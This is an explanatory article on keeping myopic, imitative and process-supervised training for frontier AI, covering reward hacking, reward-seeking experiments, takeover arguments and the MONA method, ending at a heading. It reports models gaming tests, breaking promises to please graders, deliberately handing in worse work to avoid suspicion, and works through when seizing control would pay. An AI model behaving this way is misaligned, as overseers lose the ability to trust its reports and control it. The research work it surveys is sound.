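# Proposals to keep myopia, imitation and process supervision in the training of frontier AI

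## What are myopia, imitation and process supervision in the training of an AI model?

An AI model's training is myopic if it reinforces an action only for its immediate or very near consequences. Imitation means training a model to reproduce behaviour that someone has demonstrated, with no reward to maximise. Process supervision means rewarding the way a model works instead of the result it reaches. The training of chat assistants in 2022 and 2023 had a good deal of all three, largely because the methods of the time worked that way. Some researchers think these features helped make the assistants safe, and propose that developers deliberately keep them as models grow more capable.

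The models in question are mostly large language models, which are neural networks that take in text and produce more text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each has billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers train a model in stages by adjusting these weights.

### The stages of training

Pretraining comes first and has traditionally used most of the computing power. The developer gathers a very large body of existing text. The model reads the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the actual next token a little more likely. Because the text already exists, the model doesn't try anything out or earn rewards. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports that the base version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained solely in this way.

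Fine-tuning on examples applies the same arithmetic to a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of texts, such as good answers that people have written to sample requests. It can be quick. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned a DeepMind model on about 7,000 school maths problems with worked solutions. They stopped after little more than two passes through the data because the model's predictions on held-out problems had begun to get worse.

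The later stages use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the behaviour that earned more reward more likely. Each attempt is called an episode. In RL from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare replies, a second model called a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the assistant learns to write replies that the reward model scores highly. An episode in RLHF is usually a single reply, and the rater doesn't see what the user later does with it.

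RL on checkable results replaces the rater with a program that compares a maths answer with the known solution, or runs code against tests. This reward is called outcome-based because it depends only on the final result. The model usually writes out its working, known as a chain of thought, before answering, and a correct answer reinforces all of that working, including any bad steps. For example, one model that Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers wrote that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day" before reaching the right total.

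RL on long agent tasks goes further, because the model may take hundreds of actions, such as issuing commands, reading the output and editing files, before it receives any reward. The training algorithm then has to spread credit for the result over all those actions.

| Stage | What the model imitates | Length of an episode | What the training signal depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Existing text, mostly by people | No episode | Each next token |
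| Fine-tuning on examples | Chosen demonstrations | No episode | Each token of the demonstration |
| RL from human feedback | Nothing directly | One reply, sometimes a conversation | How the reply looks to a rater |
| RL on checkable results | Nothing directly | One problem, with its chain of thought | Whether the final answer is correct |
| RL on long agent tasks | Nothing directly | Many actions, over minutes or hours | Usually the end result, such as passing tests |

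### Horizons, and what counts as a step

The horizon is how far ahead later rewards count towards training an earlier action. In ordinary RL the algorithm reinforces an action according to a sum:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action itself, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.99, a reward that arrives 100 steps later still counts for about 37% of its value. With γ at 0, only r₀ counts. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper that proposes a short-horizon training method, defines myopic optimisation as this last case.

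Whether training is myopic depends largely on what counts as a step. For Farquhar and colleagues, a step ends when the model receives a reward, or a response from its surroundings that it could react to. A chain of thought of ten thousand tokens followed by one answer is therefore a single step, because the model receives nothing from outside until it has answered. An agent that runs five commands and reads each output takes five steps. By this definition, RL on maths problems is still myopic, however long the model reasons, and the horizon lengthens with agent tasks. Uesato and colleagues count each line of reasoning as an action, so by their definition maths problems already lengthen the horizon.

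Calling a period an episode doesn't guarantee that training will make a model care only about consequences within it. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the unit that designers call an episode from the period over which training actually pressures a model to care about consequences. He cites an experiment by Krueger and colleagues in which an agent could either take 1 point for itself each day or give 10 points to the next day's agent. The designers treated each day as an episode, so a myopic learner should take the point. Simple policy-gradient methods, a common family of RL algorithms, learned to do so. But with some settings, a method called Q-learning, which also ignored the rewards of future days, learned to give the points away almost 90% of the time. Developers can also lengthen the horizon by accident, for instance by training many copies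 of a model over many games and keeping whichever does best in the last one.

### Why the three features are independent

A model can learn by RL and still learn myopically, and it can imitate work that goes on for days. Whether the signal looks at steps or results is a further choice. That gives eight combinations, all of them possible:

| Method | Horizon | Signal looks at | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
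| Imitation | Short | Steps | Copying a tutor's worked solution to a sum |
| Imitation | Short | Results | Copying only the answers from an answer key |
| Imitation | Long | Steps | Copying a recording of an engineer's week-long project, action by action |
| Imitation | Long | Results | Copying only those recorded projects that ended in a working product |
| RL | Short | Steps | Scoring each line of a proof, and training each line on its own score alone |
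| RL | Short | Results | Rewarding a one-word quiz answer if it is correct |
| RL | Long | Steps | Scoring each line of a proof, and training each line on its own score plus all later ones |
| RL | Long | Results | Rewarding an hour of programming if the finished program passes its tests |

Uesato and colleagues built a version of short-horizon RL that treated each line of a solution as a separate episode. Their program generated 96 candidates for the next line, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, and continued from there. The model then learned to copy the chosen lines.

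In the long imitation cases, "horizon" can only mean the length of the demonstrated task, because imitation has no reward. But if a developer copies only the projects that succeeded, outcomes still influence the training, because the selection acts as a reward. Uesato and colleagues also say that imitating examples filtered by their results blurs into RL. So one has to know how a developer picked the examples, not only that it used imitation.

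### A myopic signal does not guarantee a myopic model

Myopia, defined this way, is a property of the training signal. It does not determine the trained model's aims, because training selects for behaviour that scores well, and very different aims can produce the same behaviour. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recalls a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right rather than to seek the coin.

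Carlsmith applies the same idea to time, though with a thought experiment rather than a real agent. Suppose a developer trains a model to collect as many gold coins as it can in ten minutes. The model might come to aim at getting coins within ten minutes, or at getting coins over all time. If both aims earn the same reward within the ten minutes, the reward signal does nothing to remove the longer-term one. *Non-myopia stories* (2023) lists six routes by which a myopically trained system could become far-sighted. One involves imitation, since people plan ahead and a model that simulates them may pick up the habit.

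A model with only short-term aims could still act as if it had long-term ones. *Open Problems with Myopia* (2021), which distinguishes myopic training from myopic cognition, describes a button that gives an agent 1 point now but takes 10 points from every agent after the thousandth time step. A myopic agent should press it. But the agent may not know which time step it is in, and may expect other agents like it to choose as it does. If it also thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it is past the thousandth step, it expects to lose more than 1 point on average by pressing, so it holds back for purely selfish and immediate reasons.

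Pretraining is myopic in one sense but not in another. A language model is trained to predict the next token, but *How LLMs are and are not myopic* (2023) points out that the model reuses its earlier internal calculations when it predicts later tokens, so training also tunes those calculations to be useful further on. Language models also plan ahead. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2025 that Claude picks out possible rhyme words in advance and then writes a line of verse to reach one of them, and *What's the plan?* (2026) found similar planning across a range of language models. Pretraining is myopic in that it never adjusts the weights to favour an output because of what that output would cause, since the next token is already fixed in the training text. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this consequence-blindness, and adds that it weakens as text written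 by AI models enters the training data.

For the proposals to keep training myopic, consequence-blindness matters more than whether a model thinks ahead. A consequence-blind training signal never reinforces giving up reward now to get more later. Farquhar and colleagues claim only that their method removes this incentive, and the model may still have picked up far-sighted aims from somewhere else.

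### Two senses of process supervision

People use "process supervision" for two different things, and a good part of the disagreement over it comes from mixing them.

One form of process supervision is step-level reward, in which each written step of a model's reasoning gets a mark. Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid people to label steps in maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, and collected 800,000 labels. In one of their problems, the task is to find the numerator of a fraction equal to 2/5 whose denominator is 7 less than three times the numerator. A labeller would mark "the denominator is 3x − 7" and "5x = 6x − 14" as positive, but would mark a last line concluding that x is 7 as negative, since the answer is 14. A reward based only on the final answer would show that the solution had failed, but not which step was wrong.

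The other is overseer approval, in which a judge scores an action beforehand by whether it looks like a good idea, and the outcome never affects the score. *The spectrum* (2022), an essay from the research non-profit Ought, gives the example of an AI business adviser. A developer could train the adviser on the returns from its decisions, which favours whatever looks good in hindsight, or train it to propose what looks good in foresight to a human supervisor, who has AI tools to help assess the proposals.

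Overseer approval and visible reasoning can each exist without the other. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision”*, Steven Byrnes describes an AI system that thinks for five hours, unobserved and cut off from the outside world, and then proposes to send one email. If a judge scores only the proposal, this is overseer approval, even though nobody has looked at any of the reasoning. Byrnes first thought process-based supervision meant making the reasoning visible, and understood what its proponent Holden Karnofsky meant only after they exchanged 7,000 words of comments.

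Step-level reward does not limit the horizon. If a developer adds up the step scores over a long episode, as ordinary RL does, an early step can still be rewarded for setting up a later one. This leaves room for reward hacking (getting high reward in a way the designers did not want), particularly the multi-step kind, in which an early action sets up a later reward. For example, a programming agent might write very easy tests, each of them valid, and then be rewarded for poor code that passes them. A score given at each step also may not measure the quality of that step. Uesato and colleagues trained one reward model to give a score after each line, but the score was a prediction of whether the final answer would be right.

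The literature therefore uses these labels inconsistently. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) classifies RLHF as outcome-level reward, because the rating comes at the end and ignores the reasoning. By the test of overseer approval, RLHF is process supervision, because the rater judges a reply before it has had any effect. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, gives fine-tuning on examples as a standard case of outcome supervision, whereas Uesato and colleagues treat fine-tuning on worked solutions as the most process-based method they tested. A claim that process supervision works or is safe means little unless the reader knows which sense is meant.

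### From chat assistants to agents

The assistants of 2022 and 2023, such as the first ChatGPT, went through pretraining, fine-tuning on examples and RLHF. Most of their abilities came from imitation. Their RL was short-horizon and rewarded a form of overseer approval, with little step-level reward. They still learned to hack the reward by flattering raters, who tend to like replies that agree with them. Short-horizon RL did not prevent this because flattery takes only one step.

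From late 2024, starting with OpenAI's o1, developers added large amounts of RL on checkable results to produce what they call reasoning models. In that part of training, a test of the result replaced a judge's approval. In 2025 and 2026, RL on long agent tasks also lengthened the horizon. Imitation now plays a smaller part in training, but it remains because pretraining still comes first. Some advocates of process supervision had expected this shift. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) argued that process supervision was ahead at the time only because models were weak, and that outcome-based training would overtake it by a wide margin unless someone built better infrastructure for process supervision.

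### Capability cost

The reason to expect such a shift is capability cost (also called the alignment tax), which is the performance a developer gives up by choosing a safer training method. Byrnes compares two companies. One chief executive insists on process-based supervision, and the other lets the team build the most powerful AI it can by any means. The capability cost is the difference in performance between the two resulting systems.

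Each feature can limit a model's performance in a different way. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* reports an informal experiment, without published figures, on language models made myopic, so that training could no longer tune earlier calculations to help later tokens. This reduced performance minimally at 117 million weights and by more as the models got larger, up to 1.5 billion. Pure imitation limits a model to what its demonstrators can show it. Relying on overseer approval rules out good strategies that no overseer would recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

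Besides any loss in performance, process supervision can take more human labour than outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues needed human-written solutions of hundreds of tokens per problem for their process-based fine-tuning, compared with one to four tokens for a final answer alone. They also give the example of computer chip design, where a program can measure a layout's area and power consumption, but judging the design process takes detailed expert knowledge.

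The size of the performance penalty is disputed, and it may change. Byrnes thinks it may have been zero or even negative for the models of 2023 and will be very large for systems able to transform the economy. Ought was more hopeful that good tools could keep process-based systems competitive. The penalty has to be measured by how well a model does its job, not by its training reward, because a model that games its reward can score well while doing the job badly. A safer method can therefore earn less reward without doing the job any worse.

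## Why might keeping them make advanced AI safer?

Paying a capability cost makes sense only if the safer method prevents some harm. The case that it does is mostly a case against the alternative, which is RL that rewards an agent for the results of long tasks. Critics of such training argue that it could eventually produce a capable system that works against the people responsible for it. Their argument has four premises:

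1. Rewarding results reinforces any strategy that works, including strategies that nobody understands or would approve.
2. With enough of this training, a model comes to have aims its developers did not intend, such as getting a high score.
3. A model that pursues such an aim over a long horizon, and plans well enough, has reason to remove human control.
4. Testing may not reveal the problem.

Each of the three features addresses the first premise. Imitation training offers no reward that a strategy could obtain. Training on an overseer's approval reinforces only what the overseer endorses beforehand. A short horizon gives no credit for the early moves that a plan to escape human control would probably need.

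### Training for results reinforces whatever works

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), treats outcome-based reward as a form of compression. Developers want many things from an answer, including truth, sound reasoning and safety. The reward that a program computes captures only a few of them, so very different behaviours get the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated argument can both get the highest score, in which case training does not favour the proof.

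If cheating is more reliable than honest work, training will actually prefer the cheating. Geodesic, an AI safety research group, gives a toy example. A model can fail at a task, which earns 0. It can work honestly, which succeeds on 80% of tasks and so earns 0.8 on average. Or it can use a hack that always earns 1. Each round of training changes the model's leaning towards an option in proportion to

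p × (r − average reward)

where p is how often the model currently chooses the option and r is what the option earns. Suppose the model starts out failing 90% of the time, working honestly 9% of the time and hacking 1% of the time. Its average reward is 0.082. Honest work gets a push of 0.09 × (0.8 − 0.082), or about 0.065, and the hack gets about 0.009. At this stage training favours honest work by seven to one, simply because the model tries it more often.

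Now suppose the model has stopped failing and works honestly 99% of the time. Its average reward is 0.802, slightly more than honest work earns. Training therefore now makes honest work less likely and the hack more likely, and the hack slowly takes over. A better starting point delays this but does not prevent it if training goes on long enough. Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so a model that happens to find the hack early may adopt it much sooner.

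The example assumes that the grader, the automated process that scores the model's output, never catches the hack. If the grader caught it, the hack would earn 0 and the model would learn to stop using it. Much therefore depends on whether developers can close loopholes as fast as models find them.

Models do find loopholes in practice. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four games, each with a deliberate loophole, such as a chance to tamper with the reward or to grade one's own work, and reports that models trained by RL often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. Outside such games, Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists things that current AI systems routinely do to score well, including writing the expected test answers into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems in their work.

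Some of these hacks take several steps. When the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to extract information about hidden tests. Short-horizon training aims to avoid reinforcing such multi-step hacks.

But models won't necessarily learn to exploit the loopholes in their training tasks. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a collection of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. The researchers found it harder than they expected to get RL to produce any hacking. They suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used tend not to generalize hacking from one problem to another. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized it much more readily in fine-tuning experiments. This fits the formula above, since training can't reinforce a hack that the model never tries.

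### Does the model come to aim at reward?

A model can exploit a loophole because it has learned a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without pursuing a high score in general. The second premise requires a broader tendency, which researchers call reward-seeking, in which the model has some representation of its grader and acts on what it predicts the grader will reward.

Reward-seeking is hard to measure because a reward-seeker and a well-meaning model do the same thing whenever the grader rewards the right thing. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, got around this by changing what a model believes about its grader. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, style guides and meeting transcripts. One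 copy learned that the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite style, and the other learned the reverse. If each copy then writes code in the style its supposed grader prefers, the model is putting the grader ahead of the user.

The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a capable model may not believe a strange claim in a prompt, or may recognise it as a test. They tested cases where the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. To check the method, they trained three models to please one known party each. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party every time.

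They then applied it to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different points in one RL run, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and the law, so RL had not simply made the model more obedient to whoever the documents described.

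The most worrying result concerns honesty. In one test the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a restricted tool, but it can't finish the task without the tool. The researchers taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task and the other that it rewards honesty:

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
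|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The late snapshot can look more honest or far less honest than the early one, depending on which behavior it predicts will earn reward. In another test, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even ones. A late snapshot reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4.

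The strength of the trend varied between evaluations, nearly all of which involved coding, and Højmark and colleagues can't rule out that some difference between the sets of documents affected the results. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its RL on checkable results, but did not find the effect. The effect may require more RL or a more capable model than Olmo 3, or it may be particular to o3.

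Reward hacking may also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 study of reward hacking in Anthropic's production RL, by MacDiarmid and colleagues at the company, as evidence that training on open reward hacking makes models behave worse on quite different prompts. They think the model learns to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task. They made a similar measurement on a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to hack. Its average shift in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, even though the invented documents were about coding style, not cheating.

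Inoculation prompting is a partial remedy in which the training prompt permits the hack, so the model isn't disobeying when it cheats. The fact that this helps suggests that the wider misbehaviour depends partly on what the hack means in context. Developers can therefore reduce this danger without giving up RL on outcomes, although Højmark and colleagues note that models can still generalise badly after inoculation prompting.

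### Why reward-seeking might spread

RL does not make reward-seeking inevitable. *Physics of RL*, a post on the mathematics of the question, points out that a model could in principle memorise a good action for every training task and never think about reward. It also examines when training would favour reward-seeking anyway.

It treats each attempt at a task as either reward-seeking or not. If a model thinks about its grader on a fraction p of its attempts, then

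average reward = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where a is the average score when it thinks about the grader and b is the average score when it relies on skills specific to the task. If a is larger than b, shifting attempts towards grader-thinking raises the average, so training does that. But practice also raises b. If the model gets good at the task quickly enough, the advantage disappears before the habit has had time to spread.

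More varied training makes reward-seeking more likely in this model. Suppose a tenth of any gain in the habit of thinking about the grader carries over to every other task, while gains in task-specific skills don't carry over. With a single task, the habit and the skill each get one unit of reinforcement per round. With 101 tasks trained together, the habit gets 1 + 100 × 0.1 = 11 units on every task, while each task-specific skill still gets 1. The rarer the habit is at the start, the more tasks are needed for it to become dominant.

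The model is deliberately crude. For instance, it assumes that when an AI gets better at a task in the ordinary way, it does no better at that task when it thinks about the grader. A comment under the post adds that arithmetic also carries over well between tasks and has nothing to do with seeking reward. Varied training favours general abilities of every kind, and only experiments can settle whether reward-seeking grows faster than the useful ones.

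Researchers have begun to look for the training pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can deal with the cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a method for measuring which pressures make a trait more common and tests it on several RL set-ups.

A trait can spread even if it has no effect on reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies an equation from evolutionary biology, the Price equation, which relates the change in a trait's average level to how strongly the trait is associated with reproductive success. The paper replaces reproductive success with reward. In a simple simulation, a trait that played no part in the reward became more common when it tended to accompany rewarded actions, and less common when it tended to accompany poor ones. A developer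 who rewards only results may therefore spread traits that nobody chose or looked for.

None of these mechanisms requires a long horizon, so even myopic training could produce a reward-seeker. A model trained on overseer approval, for example, might aim to please the overseer. But a short horizon changes which behaviour earns reward, so a model that can earn reward only for its present action gains nothing by preparing to take control of the grader next week.

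### Why a long-term planner might remove human control

The argument about control comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), a *Science* paper whose co-authors include the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. It concerns an AI system that aims to maximise its reward and plans over long periods far more effectively than people do. If people can withhold the reward, and at some point do, the system has a strong incentive to remove their control when it gets the opportunity.

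Some invented numbers show what the argument depends on. Suppose an agent that cooperates earns 0.95 points per step on average, because people sometimes withhold its reward. It could instead spend 20 steps, earning nothing, on an attempt to seize control of the reward. The attempt has a 99% chance of success. If it works, the agent earns 1 point on every later step, and if it fails, the agent earns nothing more. Over T steps, the two choices are worth

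cooperating: 0.95 × T

seizing control: 0.99 × (T − 20)

An agent that looks 100 steps ahead expects 95 points from cooperating and about 79 from seizing control, so it cooperates. If it looks more than 495 steps ahead, it expects more from seizing control. If seizing control had only a 94% chance of success, cooperating would be better at any horizon. An agent therefore has an incentive to seize control only if it has a long horizon, is very capable, and is sometimes denied reward by people, since an agent that always got full reward would gain nothing by seizing control.

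Cohen and colleagues extend the argument from RL agents to long-term planning agents in general, including those that don't care about reward itself. A comment on *Physics of RL* imagines a health assistant trained on the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. One version might tamper with its own reward signal. Another might actually want good readings, and force the user to exercise forever while preventing anyone from switching it off. The second version doesn't care about its score, but it has just as much reason to resist control.

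The weak point in this argument is the assumption that training produces an agent with a long-term aim. Højmark and colleagues found models that act on what they think the grader rewards in the current task, which falls short of planning to control future reward. Redwood Research describes the misalignment of current systems as still somewhat incoherent, though increasingly like the pursuit of good scores. So there is evidence that such an aim is beginning to form, but not yet that it is stable or long-term. Cohen and colleagues are concerned with much more capable systems, which they propose developers should not be allowed to build.

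### Why testing might miss it

Cohen and colleagues also argue that tests are unlikely to uncover these tendencies in a sufficiently capable agent. Based on the numbers above, this is probably because an attempt to seize control has almost no chance of success in a test that people have made safe. The agent therefore cooperates, as would an agent that would never seize control. To tell the two apart, the testers would have to offer a real chance of success, which would make the test dangerous.

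Current models show a milder version of the problem. Højmark and colleagues found that models asked to choose between a grader and a user sometimes recognised the question as a test and picked the user because they expected the real graders to reward that. They also cite a case from Anthropic's safety report on its Claude Mythos model, which gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

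Reward-seeking may be hard to train away for the same reason. When developers penalise a reward-seeker for misbehaving, it may learn only that this kind of grader penalises this kind of misbehaviour. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training carried over to new situations significantly less well when the model was more aware of its graders.

But their own experiment is a test, and it revealed a tendency that ordinary observation would have missed. Researchers can also look inside models. Anthropic found internal signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where the model wrote nothing about grading. The claim that testing can't find the problem is therefore too strong for present systems. It is an open question whether such methods will work on a system that knows about them and is trying to defeat them.

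### Models with heavy RL differ widely

If outcome-based RL led reliably to cheating, one would expect every leading model to cheat a good deal, because every leading developer is expanding its use of RL. The security start-up Gray Swan found nothing of the kind when it compared models on 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
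| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The highest cheating rate is nearly 80 times the lowest, and two models from the same company have very different rates. Something other than the use of RL must account for most of the variation, perhaps better graders, more safety training or a different mix of tasks. A developer can evidently use a lot of RL to train a very capable model that rarely cheats on tests like these. A low rate is weaker evidence about a model's motives, since a reward-seeking model that expects the tester to penalise cheating would also avoid it.

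There is also evidence that developers can instil good behaviour that extends beyond the training examples. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This reduced the models' own misbehaviour to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, in which Anthropic explains how the model should act and why. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved scores on the test but not in separate audits.

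This weakens the case for restricting RL, because it suggests that other training can correct some of the harm. But it is also mildly encouraging for imitation, because a model learns from stories and explanatory documents by predicting their text, and here they affected behaviour in situations they did not describe.

### Aims that go wrong without any reward hacking

The safety argument is about strategies that earn reward in ways the designers did not want. A model can also learn the wrong aim while doing exactly what its designers want throughout training. The agent that ran to the right instead of seeking the coin, for example, had an accurate reward and exploited no loophole.

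Geodesic shows how this can happen with a second toy example. A model has two motives that produce identical, successful behaviour in training, but one of them leads to failure in new situations. Because both earn the same reward, training strengthens whichever was more common at the start. Runs that began with different mixtures of the two motives looked the same during training and behaved differently only afterwards. If real models work this way, the stages before RL matter a great deal, since they determine which motives are common when RL begins.

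In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) started from the premise that researchers still have no principled way to predict from an agent's training what it will pursue in a new environment. They trained simpler agents on more than 100 different sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

Short horizons, imitation and process supervision do not ensure that a model learns the intended motive. An overseer who approves every step sees only the situations that come up in training, and will give the same approval to two motives that lead to the same steps in those situations. The problem can also occur without reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector, trained on labelled X-rays with no reward to maximise and no future to plan for, that learned to recognise which hospital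 took the picture.

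## How can an AI be trained over short horizons and still do long tasks?

An agent trained only on immediate reward will be poor at long tasks, because the early steps of a long task usually bring no reward by themselves. Reading the documentation before writing a program, for instance, helps only later. In Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), the method that Farquhar and colleagues proposed in 2025, an overseer supplies the missing reward by judging each step on how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The agent learns from that judgement instead of from how the task turns out.

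### Earlier designs with a bounded horizon

Earlier proposals mostly limited the task itself. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), whose lead author, Michael Cohen, later led the *Science* paper on long-term planners, describes a "boxed myopic AI" that works with a human operator in a sealed room. The AI tries to maximise its reward only until the door opens and expects none afterwards, so it has nothing to gain from a plan that pays off in the outside world. The paper proves that, under its assumptions, the AI eventually reaches human-level intelligence without seeking power outside the room. The paper offers only informal arguments about the AI's behaviour before then, and calls the algorithm impractical.

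*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposed thinking of advanced AI as a large collection of services rather than a single mind with goals. LessWrong, a discussion forum, defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. In a talk at EA Global (2018), Drexler described research and development as a bundle of fairly narrow technical tasks that AI could automate. On this view, a long project is a chain of short jobs, and no single service needs a long horizon. Somebody still has to decide which jobs to run and in what order, and if an AI system does that, it may need a long horizon.

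MONA's closest precursor is Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for "approval-directed" agents, which would choose the actions an overseer would rate most highly. Farquhar and colleagues turned a similar idea into a training method and tested it.

### How MONA works

MONA training treats each step of a task in the same way:

1. The agent takes one step, such as writing a set of tests.
2. The environment may give an immediate reward for it.
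3. An overseer, who can be a person, a team or another AI model, estimates how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task, without seeing what actually follows.
4. Training makes the step more or less likely according to the sum of the reward and the approval.
5. The agent carries on from the situation it has created, and its next step gets a separate score.

In practice the agent attempts the whole task first. The training program then cuts the record into single steps and treats each one as a complete episode. The quantities that the two methods maximise at each step are

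ordinary RL: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

MONA: r₀ + A₀

where A₀ is the overseer's approval of the current step. Later rewards do not appear in the MONA sum, so nothing flows back from them. All the foresight is in A₀, and it is the overseer's foresight.

Farquhar and colleagues call a reward hack multi-step if it needs at least two steps and no single step would be enough. Using a causal diagram, they prove that an ordinary RL agent has an incentive to influence every later state and reward. A MONA agent has an incentive to influence only the immediate result of its action and the reward and overseer approval for that action. It can still gain by fooling the overseer about its current step, but it gains nothing by making the overseer easier to fool next time.

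### A worked example: tests, then code

Suppose an agent has to write ten tests for a sorting function and then write the function. A grader scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but does not check whether they cover the difficult cases. The score for the code is the share of the agent's own tests that it passes, and the score for the tests counts for a tenth as much. These rules come from an experiment by Farquhar and colleagues, slightly simplified. The results below are invented, with no discounting (γ = 1):

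| First step | Reward for the tests | Later reward for the code | Credit to the first step, ordinary RL | Credit to the first step, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Weak tests | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

The weak tests get full marks because they are all correct, and the code that follows gets full marks because the tests are easy to pass.

Suppose the agent currently writes weak tests 10% of the time. Under ordinary RL, the average credit is 0.83. The formula used earlier for Geodesic's toy example gives weak tests an upward push of 0.1 × (1.1 − 0.83) = 0.027 and thorough tests an equal push downwards, so the agent writes more weak tests each round. Under MONA, both kinds of test earn the average, so neither gets a push. The agent keeps writing mostly thorough tests, and in the second step it can raise its score only by writing code that passes them.

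In this example MONA stops the later reward from teaching the agent to write weak tests, but it doesn't teach the agent to write thorough ones. If the grader added 0.01 for good coverage, MONA would begin to favour thorough tests, whereas ordinary RL would need a bonus of more than 0.3 to outweigh the benefit of easier code. This sensitivity can also do harm, because thorough tests are harder to write and might contain more mistakes. If the grader gave them 0.09 instead of 0.1 for that reason, MONA would slowly come to favour weak tests.

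MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that fit inside one step. In the second step, the agent could write code that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer without sorting anything. Both methods would reinforce this unless the reward discouraged it in some other way.

### The test-writing experiment

Farquhar and colleagues ran this set-up on Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, with 649 short Python problems for training and 500 for evaluation. A fixed copy of the same model graded the tests, and a small penalty discouraged long code. Because Gemini was already good at such problems, the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer, which left room for improvement. They trained it ten times with ordinary RL and ten times with MONA. The two methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code also trained the model's test-writing.

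The ordinary RL agents scored higher on the tests they had written themselves, but the MONA agents wrote better programs, scoring higher on thorough tests that the researchers had kept back.

Sample answers show how the hack developed. After 300 to 400 training steps, both kinds of agent were making fewer obvious mistakes, but the ordinary RL agent was already writing narrower tests. For a function that capitalises the first and last letter of every word in a text, all its test inputs were single words or empty text, while the MONA agent's included whole sentences. By about step 500, the ordinary RL agent was typically writing the same trivial test ten times. It tested a sorting function only on the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already in order, and the function it wrote returned the list unchanged, whereas the MONA agent's function sorted the list.

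The ordinary RL agents also received a score for each step, so step-level reward alone did not prevent the hack. In another experiment, on loan decisions, ordinary RL produced an agent that secretly used information it was supposed to ignore, while MONA did not.

The researchers designed these tasks to make a multi-step hack possible, but the agents did not always adopt one. In early versions of the test-writing task, the model rarely tried to hack, and both methods produced honest agents. In another environment, where two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, the researchers expected ordinary RL to lead to collusion. The agents tried colluding but never settled on it, so MONA had no lasting hack to prevent. The bad-programmer prompt may also have affected what the agents tried, although agents trained with ordinary RL learned to write weak tests without it too. The results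 are good evidence of what each method does once a model has found a multi-step hack, but they provide little evidence of how often models will find one.

### Longer horizons in a gridworld

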